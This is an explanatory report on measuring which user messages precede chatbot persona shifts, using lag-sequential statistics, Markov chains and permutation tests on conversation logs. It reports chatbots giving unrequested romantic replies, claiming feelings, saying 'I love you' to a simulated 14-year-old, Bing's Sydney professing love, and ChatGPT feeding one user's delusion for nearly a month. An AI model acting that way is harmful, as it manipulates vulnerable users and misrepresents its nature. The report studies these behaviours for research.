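# Turn-level contingency analysis: measuring which user messages precede persona shifts in chatbots

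## What is measured: user moves, persona shifts and conversation logs

Turn-level contingency analysis uses conversation logs to measure how much more often a chatbot behaves in a certain way after one kind of user message than after other kinds. Psychologists developed the underlying technique, sequential analysis, to study how people respond to one another. Applied to chatbots, it can track shifts in persona, which is the character a chatbot presents, including its tone, its claims about itself and its relation to the user. Most general-purpose chatbots answer as a helpful assistant by default, but in some conversations they start answering as a lover, a being with feelings or a named character. Researchers use the analysis to find which user messages tend to come just before these shifts.

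It is hard to tell from a single exchange how much a user's message changed the chatbot's reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots real people's recorded conversations up to a certain user message and scored each new reply. When that message was "I love you", GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answered "I love you too, baby. So much." The user's message seems to have prompted this reply, but the model might have answered tenderly at that point whatever the user had typed. The researchers had picked conversations that contained this sort of behaviour, so the earlier messages may well have been affectionate already. The reply was also unusual for this model, which showed relationship behaviour (romance, friendship or a claim to a unique bond) in only 11.8% of its scored replies.

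Other users have had cooler answers. Inquirer's *Man professes love for ChatGPT, receives surprising reply* describes a Reddit user who, after a long conversation in February 2025, asked ChatGPT whether it was okay to feel love for it. Part of the reply was "I won't pretend I can love you back". In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained both kinds of answer within one conversation. They had a language model play a 14-year-old who kept asking GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, to say "I love you". The chatbot declined the first two requests, said the words as explicit pretence at the third, hedged at the next three, and replied to the seventh with only "I love you". The requests varied in wording but asked for much the same thing, so the message just before a reply is unlikely to fully explain it.

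### What a reply depends on

A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text in its input, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The same message can therefore get different replies.

The input, known as the context, holds a good deal more than the latest message. It usually begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company or app developer writes and that the user normally does not see. Some products add saved memory, which consists of notes or extracts from the user's earlier chats. Then comes the conversation itself, including the chatbot's own earlier replies, with the newest user message at the end. In symbols, the model supplies

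P(reply | system prompt, saved memory, conversation so far, newest user message)

where the upright bar means "given". Training fixes how the model turns these inputs into probabilities, and talking to it does not normally alter that.

Changing any one of these inputs can change the reply. Mock and colleagues ran their simulated conversations with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to limit emotional dependence. With that prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Moore and colleagues found in their replay test that each additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points, even after they accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown that behaviour in the conversation. Different models can also reply differently to the same input. When a user in one recorded conversation wrote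 "I told you originally I would make you feel things", GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the larger GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel "what it means to be the one who is reset".

Saved memory is harder to isolate, but users' habits show why it matters. In Semafor's *ChatGPT*, people with chatbot partners said that the personality they had built up disappeared when a chat reached its length limit. Many wrote "transition documents" describing the relationship and pasted them into the next chat to restore the personality. This kind of persona exists as text in the context, so it disappears when that text is gone.

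An analyst working from logs usually has only part of that text. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) excluded messages that ChatGPT's export files flag as hidden from the user, and noted that such messages can still influence the visible reply. An instruction missing from the transcript may therefore have caused a shift that looks spontaneous.

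The default persona comes from training. A model trained only to predict text can continue a document in almost any voice, since its training text contains almost every kind of speaker. In post-training, developers train it further on example dialogues and on human or AI preferences between replies, until a polite, helpful assistant becomes by far the most probable speaker. The system prompt often reinforces this persona, but other characters remain possible. Text that looks unlike an exchange with an assistant makes another character more probable. Once the chatbot has answered in that character, its answer becomes part of the context and can make the next reply more likely to stay in character.

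In one example from the replay test, a user wrote of wanting to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception" and its autonomy. The reasoning text that Qwen3.5-397B produced before answering described the exchange as a role-play that had been under way for some time, in which the model should keep the persona without claiming real sentience. Its reply addressed the user as "my love" and mentioned "the mission I was born for".

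### Three behaviours, requested or not

Three kinds of persona shift recur in the research. In romance, the chatbot expresses attraction, affection or desire for a romantic relationship with the user. In a sentience claim, it states or implies that it is conscious, is alive or has feelings. In role adoption, it answers as a character other than the assistant, such as a boyfriend, a prophet or a figure from the user's screenplay.

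Romance, claims of emotion or sentience, and role adoption can overlap. "I love you too, baby" is romantic and also attributes an emotion to the speaker. In the log study, Moore and colleagues list "I love you" from a chatbot as an example of a sentience claim, so one sentence can count as both romance and a sentience claim. They also count romantic role-play between user and chatbot as romance, and they have no separate label for role adoption, although some of their participants had the chatbot play a character for long stretches. The behaviours can also occur separately, which a study that combines all three will miss. After GPT-5.6 Luna had typed "I love you" for the simulated teenager, it still declined to say that it meant it, saying it had no feelings.

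It also matters whether the user asked for the shift. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) describes a woman, Ayrin, who instructed ChatGPT to respond to her as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive and protective". When it did so, it was following her instruction. A shift is unrequested if the context contains no request for the new persona. Unrequested shifts are more worrying if the concern is that chatbots draw people into relationships they did not seek. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who described delusional episodes involving chatbots. Several had started with practical tasks, and some reported romantic attachments that had not been part of their original aim.

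Many persona shifts are neither clearly requested nor clearly unrequested. One participant in the log study had the chatbot play a character while writing a screenplay, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. The participant requested the character, but it is a matter of judgement whether that request covered the love letters. A chatbot can also stay in a role after the task has ended, or take the role from saved instructions that don't appear in the log. A study therefore needs a rule for how far back to look for a request, and the number of unrequested shifts it counts will depend on that rule.

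### Turning messages into counts

Researchers first divide the conversation into units they can count. In this report, a turn is one message from either the user or the chatbot, but other sources use the term differently. Microsoft has used "turn" for a question together with its answer, which would be two turns here. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on screenshots of chats, counts each message bubble as a turn and groups consecutive bubbles from one speaker into a "macro turn". A phrase such as "within three turns" can therefore cover quite different lengths of conversation.

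A user move is what a user's message does, such as declaring love, treating the chatbot as a person, or proposing a role. A code is a defined label for a message, such as "chatbot expresses romantic interest". A human reader or a language model applies codes to every message, and researchers then count how often one code follows another.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 user messages, each with one chatbot reply, and coders have marked which messages declare love and which replies are romantic.

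| | Romantic reply | Other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a declaration of love | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After any other message | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate of romantic replies is how often they occur overall, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The conditional probability of a romantic reply given a declaration is the share of declarations that get one, which is 30 in 50, or 60%. After all other messages, the share is 70 in 950, or about 7.4%. The contingency is the difference between the last two percentages, nearly 53 percentage points. Other measures of contingency, including ratios and odds ratios, can make the same data look more or less dramatic.

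The direction of the condition matters. In this table, 60% of declarations got a romantic reply, but only 30% of romantic replies followed a declaration. A contingency also does not by itself imply a cause. If most of the 50 declarations came late in conversations that were already romantic, the chatbot might have replied romantically at those points anyway.

### From Sydney to donated logs

Public attention to persona shifts began with single conversations. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology and later known as Sydney. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with it for two hours. Fortune (2023) reported that it went from cordial to mistrustful to openly professing love for him. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that the declaration came "out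 of nowhere". He had, however, asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, which invited it to speak as something other than a search assistant. We can't tell whether the question led to the declaration, because there is no version of the conversation without it to compare.

Microsoft's engineers suspected conversation length. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's post on the first week of testing, reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce repetitive answers or answers outside the intended tone. It gave two explanations: very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and the model at times reflected the tone of the user's messages. On 17 February, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was capping conversations at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, with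 the context cleared at the end of each session. Within days it relaxed the limits to 6 and 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). The cap limited accumulated context whatever its content, so it did not reveal which user messages, if any, were responsible. Because it shortened every conversation at once, its effects could not be used to tell the two explanations apart.

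A second wave of reports came in 2025 and mostly concerned GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. Users announced that they had "awakened" a persona, often one with a name and a mystical vocabulary of spirals and recursion. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, for such cases. She found almost none before January 2025, a few in the following months and many more from the start of April. The increase began before 10 April, when ChatGPT gained a memory feature that let it draw on past chats, so she suspected a 27 March update to the model more than the memory feature. In the few transcripts she found, users had often opened with a "seed", a prompt written to call up such a persona. She tried several seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. To her surprise, romantic or sexual role-play did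 not seem to be a factor.

Lopez's collection offers several candidate triggers: a kind of opening message, a change to the model, and a change to its memory. Her trial of the seeds comes close to estimating a conditional probability, but she made only a handful of attempts and didn't count how often the same persona turns up unprompted. The rest of the collection consists of anecdotes, which she found because a persona had appeared and someone had posted about it. Such anecdotes come almost entirely from the cell with 30 in the table above. People seldom post about a declaration of love that got a polite refusal, and nobody posts the 880 ordinary exchanges. Without those cells, we can't calculate the base rate needed to tell a striking sequence of messages from a common one.

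Chu and colleagues gathered over 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots, but even a sample this large is selective because users chose which moments to post, typically about five messages at a time. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, instead analysed a complete record of more than a million words of chat from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month in the belief that the world's fate was in his hands. A complete record includes the dull stretches as well as the alarming ones, so researchers can use it to count how often something happens, although the result here describes only one user.

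Counting across users became possible in 2026, when Moore and colleagues published their analysis of 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. The logs include declarations that did and did not get a romantic reply, as well as romantic replies that did not follow a declaration.

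## Sequential analysis: lag tables, association measures and Markov chains

Two traditions of studying how one utterance leads to the next predate chatbots. Conversation analysts read individual exchanges closely, while lag-sequential analysts code events and count how often one follows another. Turn-level contingency analysis is a form of lag-sequential analysis, but conversation analysis is relevant to deciding which messages are worth counting.

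### Reading exchanges and counting them

The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed conversation analysis with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They transcribed recordings in fine detail and studied them case by case to see what the speakers themselves treated as a fitting response. They found that much talk comes in adjacency pairs, in which the first utterance leads people to expect a particular kind of response. People expect an answer after a question, for example, or acceptance or refusal after an offer, and they notice if it doesn't come.

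People tend to agree or accept quickly and plainly, but they delay a disagreement or refusal, soften it and give reasons. Conversation analysts call this a preference for agreement, where "preference" refers to the form of the response, not what the speaker privately wants. Similarly, "I love you too" can stand on its own as a reply to "I love you", whereas a refusal normally comes with an apology or an explanation. A single romantic reply from a chatbot may therefore be just the usual second part of a pair, which is one reason to check whether the romance continues in later turns.

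In *Reflections on Quantification in the Study of Conversation* (1993), Schegloff had doubts about counting conversational behaviour. One example he discussed was measuring sociability in laughs per minute. People laugh, or pointedly don't laugh, at moments when laughter would be a response to something, so the denominator should be the number of such moments, not minutes. He saw a similar problem with the numerator, because an analyst must first establish which behaviours serve the same function.

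Tanya Stivers defended coding in *Coding Social Interaction* (2015). Codes lose detail, but they help researchers answer questions that close reading of single cases can't, such as how a practice varies with the speaker or what it tends to lead to. She wanted close reading to come first so that the codes match distinctions speakers themselves make.

Lag-sequential analysis starts from coded events. The psychologist Gene Sackett set out the method in 1979 for research on infants. In the same period, John Gottman used sequential methods to study married couples and found that unhappy partners were especially likely to answer negative remarks with negative remarks. Roger Bakeman and Vicenç Quera later wrote GSEQ, a program that many researchers still use for the calculations. *Executive Functions Assessment in a Child with Autism* summarizes the method's purpose with the question "what tends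 to follow what?" The analyst picks a first event, called the criterion or given event, and a second, called the target, and measures the contingency between them.

### One table, several measures

Suppose a log contains 400 user messages, each with one chatbot reply. Coders mark 50 of the user messages as romantic. The chatbot gives a romantic reply to 30 of those 50 messages and to 35 of the other 350.

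| | Romantic reply | Other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a romantic message | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After any other message | 35 | 315 | 350 |
| Total | 65 | 335 | 400 |

Researchers can summarise these four counts in at least eight ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a romantic message | 30 / 50 | 0.60 | How often romantic messages get a romantic reply |
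| Probability after any other message | 35 / 350 | 0.10 | How often the remaining messages get one |
| Base rate | 65 / 400 | 0.1625 | How often replies are romantic overall |
| Probability ratio | 0.60 / 0.10 | 6.0 | How many times as likely the reply is after a romantic message |
| Odds ratio | (30 × 315) / (20 × 35) | 13.5 | The same comparison, made in odds |
| Expected count | 50 × 65 / 400 | 8.1 | How many of the 50 would get a romantic reply if message and reply were unrelated |
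| Adjusted residual | see below | 9.0 | How far the observed 30 lies from 8.1, in standard errors |
| Yule's Q | (9,450 − 700) / (9,450 + 700) | 0.86 | The odds ratio on a scale from −1 to 1 |

The probability ratio is the easiest to explain, but its maximum is low when the reply is common. If half of the other messages got romantic replies, the ratio could not exceed 2. It also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The ratio here is 6 for romantic replies, but non-romantic replies have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90, which give a ratio of about 0.44 rather than one sixth.

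Switching the outcome turns an odds ratio of 13.5 into 1/13.5. The odds ratio also stays the same whether the analyst works forwards from messages to replies or backwards from replies to messages. However, people read "13.5" as "13.5 times as likely", which is more than double the true figure. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the behaviour is rare. With probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001, both are about 6.

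Yule's Q is (OR − 1) / (OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio. A Q of 0 means no association. Its weakness is that a single empty cell can push it to −1 or 1. For example, if a log held only three romantic messages and all three got romantic replies, Q would be 1.

The adjusted residual measures how surprising the count is, given the totals:

adjusted residual = (observed − expected) / √[expected × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share)]

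The row share is the proportion of messages that are romantic (50/400 = 0.125), and the column share is the same proportion for replies (0.1625). The result is (30 − 8.125) / √(8.125 × 0.875 × 0.8375), or about 9.0. Earlier researchers had left out the row-share term, in effect treating the base rate as known in advance when they had estimated it from the same data. Paul Allison and Jeffrey Liker corrected this in 1982. Without their correction, the result would be 8.4.

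By convention, researchers look for residuals above 1.96 or below −1.96, which unrelated events would produce about 5% of the time. *Lag sequential analysis of offensive efficiency in women’s wheelchair basketball* calls a value above 1.96 "activation" and one below −1.96 "inhibition". The calculation only compares a count with its expected value, so it can't establish the mechanism those words suggest. A large residual also does not necessarily mean a strong association, because residuals grow with the square root of the amount of data. With the same proportions, the residual is 4.0 in a log of 80 user messages and 17.9 in a log of 1,600, while the odds ratio is 13.5 in both. If researchers test 20 user codes against 20 chatbot codes, they should expect about 20 of the 400 results to pass the threshold by chance.

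A confidence interval for the odds ratio shows both the size of the association and its uncertainty. For this table, the 95% interval runs from about 6.9 to 26, assuming the messages are independent. The interval is wide mostly because some cells have small counts, which is why researchers set minimums. *A Mixed Methods Framework for Psychoanalytic Group Therapy* gives a minimum of 30 rows of coded data. Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, used a stricter rule and dropped any transition with an expected count of five or less. The stricter rule suits chatbot logs better because persona shifts can be rare. If 2% of user messages declare love and 3% of replies are romantic, a log needs more than 8,300 user messages before the expected count for a declaration followed by a romantic reply reaches five.

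None of these measures addresses Schegloff's point about denominators. Suppose that 250 of the 350 "other" messages ask for help with code or recipes and get no romantic replies, while the remaining 100 are personal and get all 35 romantic replies. The probability of a romantic reply is then 0.60 after a romantic message and 0.35 after one of these personal messages. Using only the personal messages for comparison lowers the probability ratio from 6.0 to 1.7 and the odds ratio from 13.5 to 2.8, although the log is the same. Both comparisons are legitimate, but using all 350 messages mostly separates personal talk from practical talk, while using only the 100 personal ones comes closer to isolating the romantic wording. Readers therefore need to know which messages were counted as "other" to interpret a published ratio.

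### Later turns and windows

The chatbot's immediate reply is at lag 1. The user's next message is at lag 2 and the chatbot's next reply at lag 3, so from any user message the odd lags lead to the chatbot and the even lags lead back to the user. An analyst makes a new table for each lag *k* and compares

P(romantic reply at lag k | romantic message at lag 0)

with the matching probability after other messages. If the difference shows up at lag 1 and has gone by lag 3, the chatbot probably returned a phrase and moved on. If it is still there at lag 21, something in the conversation has lasted.

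Negative lags count backwards from the criterion to earlier messages and are a useful check in chatbot logs. If a romantic user message tends to have a romantic chatbot message at lag −1, the chatbot was often affectionate already, and the user may have been responding to it.

Lags can also be measured in time. *Structural analyses in the study of behavior* distinguishes counting by position from counting every target event within a set time before or after the criterion event, regardless of how many other events occur in between. Position is usually the safer choice for chatbots, because a user may reply within seconds or after a week, and the text in the chatbot's context can be the same either way.

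Many researchers prefer to count a behaviour if it appears at least once within a window of the next few messages. This catches delayed responses, but it also raises the probability expected by chance. For example, if a romantic message raises the probability of a romantic reply from 0.10 to 0.60 for the next reply only, the probability of at least one romantic reply in a window of five is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or 74%. After any other message it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The ratio between the two probabilities drops from 6 to 1.8, even though the probability after a romantic message rises from 60% to 74%. A windowed probability therefore needs a baseline from windows of the same length. Windows that run past the end of a conversation also need separate treatment.

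Choosing a window is partly a matter of judgement, so it helps to try several. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From GenAI Virtual Patient Dialogue Logs to Teacher-Interpretable Process Evidence*, analysed 1,030 conversations in which medical students took a history from a chatbot playing a patient. They looked at which kinds of question occurred together within four consecutive student turns, then repeated the analysis with windows of three, five and six. They handled immediate transitions separately, because questions that often occur close together need not come in a fixed order.

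### Transitions that cannot happen

In most chat logs the user and the chatbot alternate, so one user message never directly follows another. If an analyst puts both speakers into one sequence and the software assumes that any turn can follow any other, the expected counts for replies to user messages will be too low. The 400 messages and 400 replies above make 800 turns with 799 transitions, so the expected number of romantic replies to romantic user messages would be 50 × 65 / 799, or about 4.1. The calculation should include only the 400 transitions from user to chatbot, which give the 8.1 in the table.

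Using 4.1 makes every link from user to chatbot look stronger than it is. The adjusted residual for the 30 romantic replies rises from 9.0 to 13.9. Even if romantic messages had received only 8 romantic replies, almost exactly the number expected by chance, the residual would be 2.1, above the 1.96 threshold.

Statisticians call the impossible cells structural zeros. When user and chatbot messages strictly alternate, an analyst can avoid these cells by making one table for transitions from user to chatbot and another for transitions from chatbot to user. If the analyst merges neighbouring messages that have the same code, no code can follow itself, so the impossible cells lie along the diagonal of the table. Software then has to adjust the expected counts repeatedly until they match the row and column totals, while keeping the impossible cells at zero.

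### Markov chains and their tests

A lag table deals with one pair of events at a time. A Markov chain describes the whole sequence as a series of moves between states, and in its simplest form, called first-order, the next state depends only on the current one. Saqr, Kaliisa and colleagues (2024), in *Transition Network Analysis*, write this condition, the Markov property, in a form equivalent to

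P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | current state)

The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is the number of times *j* followed *i*, divided by the number of times any state followed *i*. These probabilities form the transition matrix, a grid with one row per current state, and each row adds up to 1. In the worked example, the row for a romantic user message is 0.60 and 0.40, and the row for any other user message is 0.10 and 0.90.

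A researcher also decides which earlier messages count as the current state. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which describes a dataset of spoken health conversations, uses one matrix for how each user act depends on the user's previous act and another for how each system act depends on the user's current act. These matrices were enough to generate plausible dialogue outlines. They would suit persona shifts badly, because they don't allow a chatbot's affectionate reply to affect what the user does next, or its earlier replies to affect its later ones.

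In 1957 T. W. Anderson and Leo Goodman worked out how to test whether a chain fits. Their likelihood-ratio tests compare a simpler model with a fuller one, using

G² = 2 × Σ observed count × ln(observed count / count expected under the simpler model)

The sum is over all transitions. If the simpler model is right, G² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra free probabilities in the fuller model.

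A test of order measures how many previous states help predict the next one. The simplest version compares a model in which the previous message has no effect with a first-order chain. For the table of 400 messages, G² is about 60 on one degree of freedom, and the 5% critical value is 3.84. The next version compares the first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the previous two. With *s* states, this test has s(s − 1)² degrees of freedom.

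Stationarity means that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a conversation. A researcher might test this by splitting each conversation into thirds, estimating a matrix for each third and comparing the fit with that of a single matrix. A chatbot that becomes more likely to return affection as the chat grows longer would fail this test.

Homogeneity means that the same matrix applies to every conversation. The test has the same form, with a separate matrix for each conversation or group of conversations. It becomes unreliable when conversations are short, because most cells then hold only one or two transitions. Li and colleagues avoided pooling. Because their students worked on five different cases in five weeks, Li and colleagues estimated separate matrices for each week and for highly and poorly rated consultations.

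The three properties are easy to confuse. If some users have romantic conversations and others never do, earlier romantic messages will help predict the next one in the pooled data, even if the previous message makes no difference within each conversation. This happens because the earlier messages indicate which kind of conversation it is. A test of order will then indicate memory in the chain, even though the cause is a difference between users.

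### When a persona lasts for many turns

A first-order chain mostly leaves out persistence, the defining feature of a persona. The table below also sorts the same 400 messages by whether the chatbot's previous reply was romantic.

| Previous reply | User's message | Number of messages | Romantic replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | Romantic | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Romantic | Other | 30 | 25 | 83% |
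| Other | Romantic | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Other | Other | 320 | 10 | 3% |

The totals match the earlier table, but the sixfold difference has almost disappeared. After a romantic reply, the chatbot gave another one 83% of the time, whatever the user wrote. After any other reply, romantic replies were rare, following 7% of romantic user messages and 3% of other messages. Only 15 romantic messages fell into this second group, too few to tell whether the two rates differ. Romantic messages had seemed to have a large effect because the other 35 of the 50 came straight after a romantic reply.

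An analyst can detect this problem without a third variable by multiplying out the matrix and comparing its predictions for later lags with the data. A first-order chain fitted to these counts gives a 27% chance of a romantic reply at lag 3 after a romantic user message. If replies instead follow the pattern in the second table, the chance is about 51%. Observed contingencies that fade much more slowly than the chain predicts are good evidence of a longer memory.

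Episode lengths are another check on whether a first-order chain fits. In a hypothetical log of 100 episodes in which a chatbot takes on a role, 90 last one reply and ten last 41. Of the 500 replies in a role, 400 lead to another reply in a role, so the first-order probability of staying is 0.80. With that probability, about 20 episodes would be expected to last one reply, and 0.01 to last 41 or more. In the log, the probability of staying is actually 10% after the first reply in a role and 97.5% after any later one. A second-order chain captures this difference, and the likelihood-ratio test comparing it with the first-order chain gives a statistic of about 342 on one degree of freedom.

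Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, argue that Markov methods suit conversations with language models because the models' limited context windows resemble the short memory of a Markov chain. The comparison is weak because a language model is a Markov chain only if the "current state" is the entire text in the window, whereas the chains in transition-network studies reduce that state to one code for the last event. In the replay tests by Moore and colleagues, longer histories brought more relationship behaviour, which also suggests that the last event alone is not enough to predict what the model does next.

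In *From Dialogue to Task*, Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026) fitted first-order Markov chains to 2,969 sequences of students' work with AI companions, but cautioned that such models capture only dependence on the preceding step. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) goes beyond one step by estimating the probability of a kind of turn after several earlier turns of the same kind.

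As a chain's memory lengthens, the data soon become too sparse to estimate it. With 10 codes, a first-order chain has 90 free probabilities, a second-order chain has 900 and a third-order chain has 9,000. Analysts can keep the number down by adding just one summary of the past, such as the number of replies since the persona first appeared, or by using a latent-state model, which treats the persona as a hidden condition lasting over many messages.

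### Permutation tests

Long episodes also make the usual significance tests unreliable, because those tests assume each transition is independent. Forty-one replies in one role-play are closer to one piece of evidence than to 41. A permutation test avoids this assumption by repeatedly shuffling the logged data to estimate what chance would produce.

To test the contingency between romantic messages and romantic replies, the analyst leaves the replies where they are and shuffles the labels on the user's messages. After each shuffle the analyst recalculates the difference between the two probabilities. The p-value is

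(1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

The result depends on what the shuffle preserves. Labels should stay within their own conversation, because moving them between conversations would mix affectionate users with businesslike ones, and a difference between users could then pass for a contingency. Shuffling freely within a conversation still breaks up runs of romantic messages, so the labels change more often than they would in real logs. One solution is to shift the whole series of labels by a random number of turns, moving those that fall off the end to the beginning. This preserves the runs while breaking their alignment with the replies.

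To compare two groups, such as two chatbots, the analyst shuffles whole conversations between the groups. The analyst can also use a bootstrap, repeatedly sampling whole conversations with replacement and recalculating the probabilities for each sample to see how much they vary.

### A precedent from motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, in which the therapist tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing. These statements are called change talk, and arguments for staying the same are called counter-change talk or sustain talk. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, William Miller and Gary Rose proposed that the therapist's training influences what therapist and client do in the session, which in turn influences the outcome. Sequential analysis was a way to test the middle link in this chain,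 between what the therapist does and what the client says.

Moyers and Martin (2006), in *Therapist influence on client language during motivational interviewing sessions*, found that clients were more likely to produce change talk, and less likely to produce sustain talk, just after the therapist did something motivational interviewing recommends. *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy* reports the same pattern. It also reports that behaviour the method discourages, such as confronting the client, tended to come before counter-change talk.

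Gosens and colleagues show in more detail which therapist utterances precede which client responses. They coded 35 sessions with four clients who had mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning and a substance use disorder. After the therapist asked about change, clients responded with change talk 186 times, compared with 37 expected by chance. They did so 52% of the time, and the odds ratio of 10.89 implies a rate of about 9% after everything else the therapist said. When the therapist asked about reasons not to change, clients responded with counter-change talk 46% of the time (odds ratio 16.2).

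This contingency is real, but it arises partly because a question and its answer form an adjacency pair, in which the answer is expected to address the question. Someone who answers a question about reasons for quitting will probably mention one, and coders will mark it as change talk. Similarly, if a user asks a chatbot "Do you love me?", almost any direct answer is about love.

Affirming clients or emphasising their control over the decision had much less effect in the same sessions. Clients followed these recommended statements with change talk 44 times, against 43 expected. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports a similar result from 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia, who responded neutrally to such statements nine times out of ten. The difference from earlier findings may be partly due to coding. Gosens and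 colleagues coded questions and reflections separately, while some other researchers counted them as recommended behaviours. A broad code such as "affectionate message" could likewise combine questions that invite romance with simple thank-yous.

Gosens and colleagues pooled all the sessions and so treated thousands of utterances from four people as independent, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Their table also marks an odds ratio of 0.82 as significant, although its confidence interval (0.51 to 1.33) includes 1.

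The practical advice for therapists was to ask about reasons for change and reflect them back when clients give them, which Gosens and colleagues called powerful skills for evoking change talk. Whether change talk leads to change is less certain. *Project PREMIR*, from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, analysed 118 recorded sessions and found that clients who produced more change talk did better at the end of treatment, but that the talk accounted for little of the variation in their drinking. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* reports that a later meta-analysis found no clear link between the amount of change talk and outcomes, but did find one for the proportion of change talk to sustain talk. A strong contingency within a conversation can be only weakly connected to what happens afterwards,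 and this applies equally to romantic replies from chatbots and harm to users.

### Transition networks on chats with AI

Transition network analysis, which Saqr and colleagues introduced in education research, draws a Markov chain as a diagram. Each state is a point, and each transition is an arrow labelled with its probability. Researchers can look for loops and for states that many arrows enter. They can also use a bootstrap, which resamples the data, to remove arrows that aren't stable across the samples.

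One recent application has states for both the user and the chatbot. In *Penny*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) studied 119 Japanese pupils who exchanged 21,061 messages over four months with a GPT-4o-based chatbot for practising English. After the chatbot, Penny, gave corrective feedback, pupils revised their writing about 43% of the time and typed a message to it about 38% of the time. It answered 44% of those messages with more corrections and 56% with ordinary conversation.

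Those last two figures are conditional probabilities, which don't by themselves establish a contingency. Conversation made up 56% of Penny's replies to typed messages but only 31% of Penny's messages overall, because pupils could also press a button to have their work checked, and the button was designed to produce corrective feedback every time. Without those automatic responses, conversation accounts for 56% of Penny's messages, the same as after a typed message. Because the researchers used a single code for everything the pupils typed, their network also can't show which kinds of message drew conversation and which drew corrections.

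Typed messages made up 18.8% of events among the stronger pupils and 17.8% among the weaker ones. Woollaston and colleagues reported the overall difference in behaviour as statistically significant, using a test that treats all 63,328 events as independent. Individual pupils sent between 7 and 917 messages, so a few very talkative pupils could account for the one-percentage-point gap. Randomly shuffling whole pupils between the two groups would be a fairer test, because it uses the pupil rather than the event as the unit of analysis.

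Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, shuffled whole groups. They randomly assigned 224 students to 97 three-person chats about a film plot. Some groups were all students, but in others one member was secretly a chatbot instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. The probability that a challenge came straight after a new idea was 0.26 higher with the contrarian chatbot than with the supportive one. Relative to chance, this was the largest difference they reported between the two (p = 0.001). They also point out that an arrow that survives their bootstrap is only a stable conditional probability. Unlike a large adjusted residual, it doesn't show that a transition is more common than expected by chance.

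The researchers chose the persona and measured what happened to the conversation, rather than looking for the user messages that come before a persona shift. Their states also recorded each message's type but not its sender, so "idea, then challenge" could be a student followed by the chatbot or the other way round. The chatbots produced most of the challenges, as their instructions required. The network therefore can't show how far the students became more argumentative.

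## How messages are labelled, and what labelling errors do to the result

To build a table of messages and replies, researchers must first turn each exported file into a single sequence and code its messages. Both steps can introduce errors, and some errors can produce an apparent contingency where none exists. Moore and colleagues documented both steps for their log study and tested how well the labelling worked.

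### From an export to a sequence

Ten of the 19 participants supplied their ChatGPT data exports, while the others supplied PDFs, Word documents or a web page. The exports record which model wrote each reply and when, but the PDFs had no timestamps.

ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree. When a user regenerates a reply, the export keeps both versions, and when a user edits an earlier message, a new branch starts at that point. Moore and colleagues kept only the branch marked as current in each conversation or, if none was marked, the deepest branch.

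Keeping only the current branch can inflate a contingency. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of giving a romantic reply to a declaration of love, and the user regenerates up to twice whenever the reply isn't romantic. The final reply will be romantic 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so the chatbot will look far more responsive in the log than it is. Regenerating to avoid romantic replies has the opposite effect. The discarded replies are worth keeping because they respond to exactly the same text, and so give a rough idea of how often the model turns romantic at that point.

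The sequence leaves out hidden messages, but an analyst can still record which conversations had them and check whether the contingency differs between those conversations and the rest.

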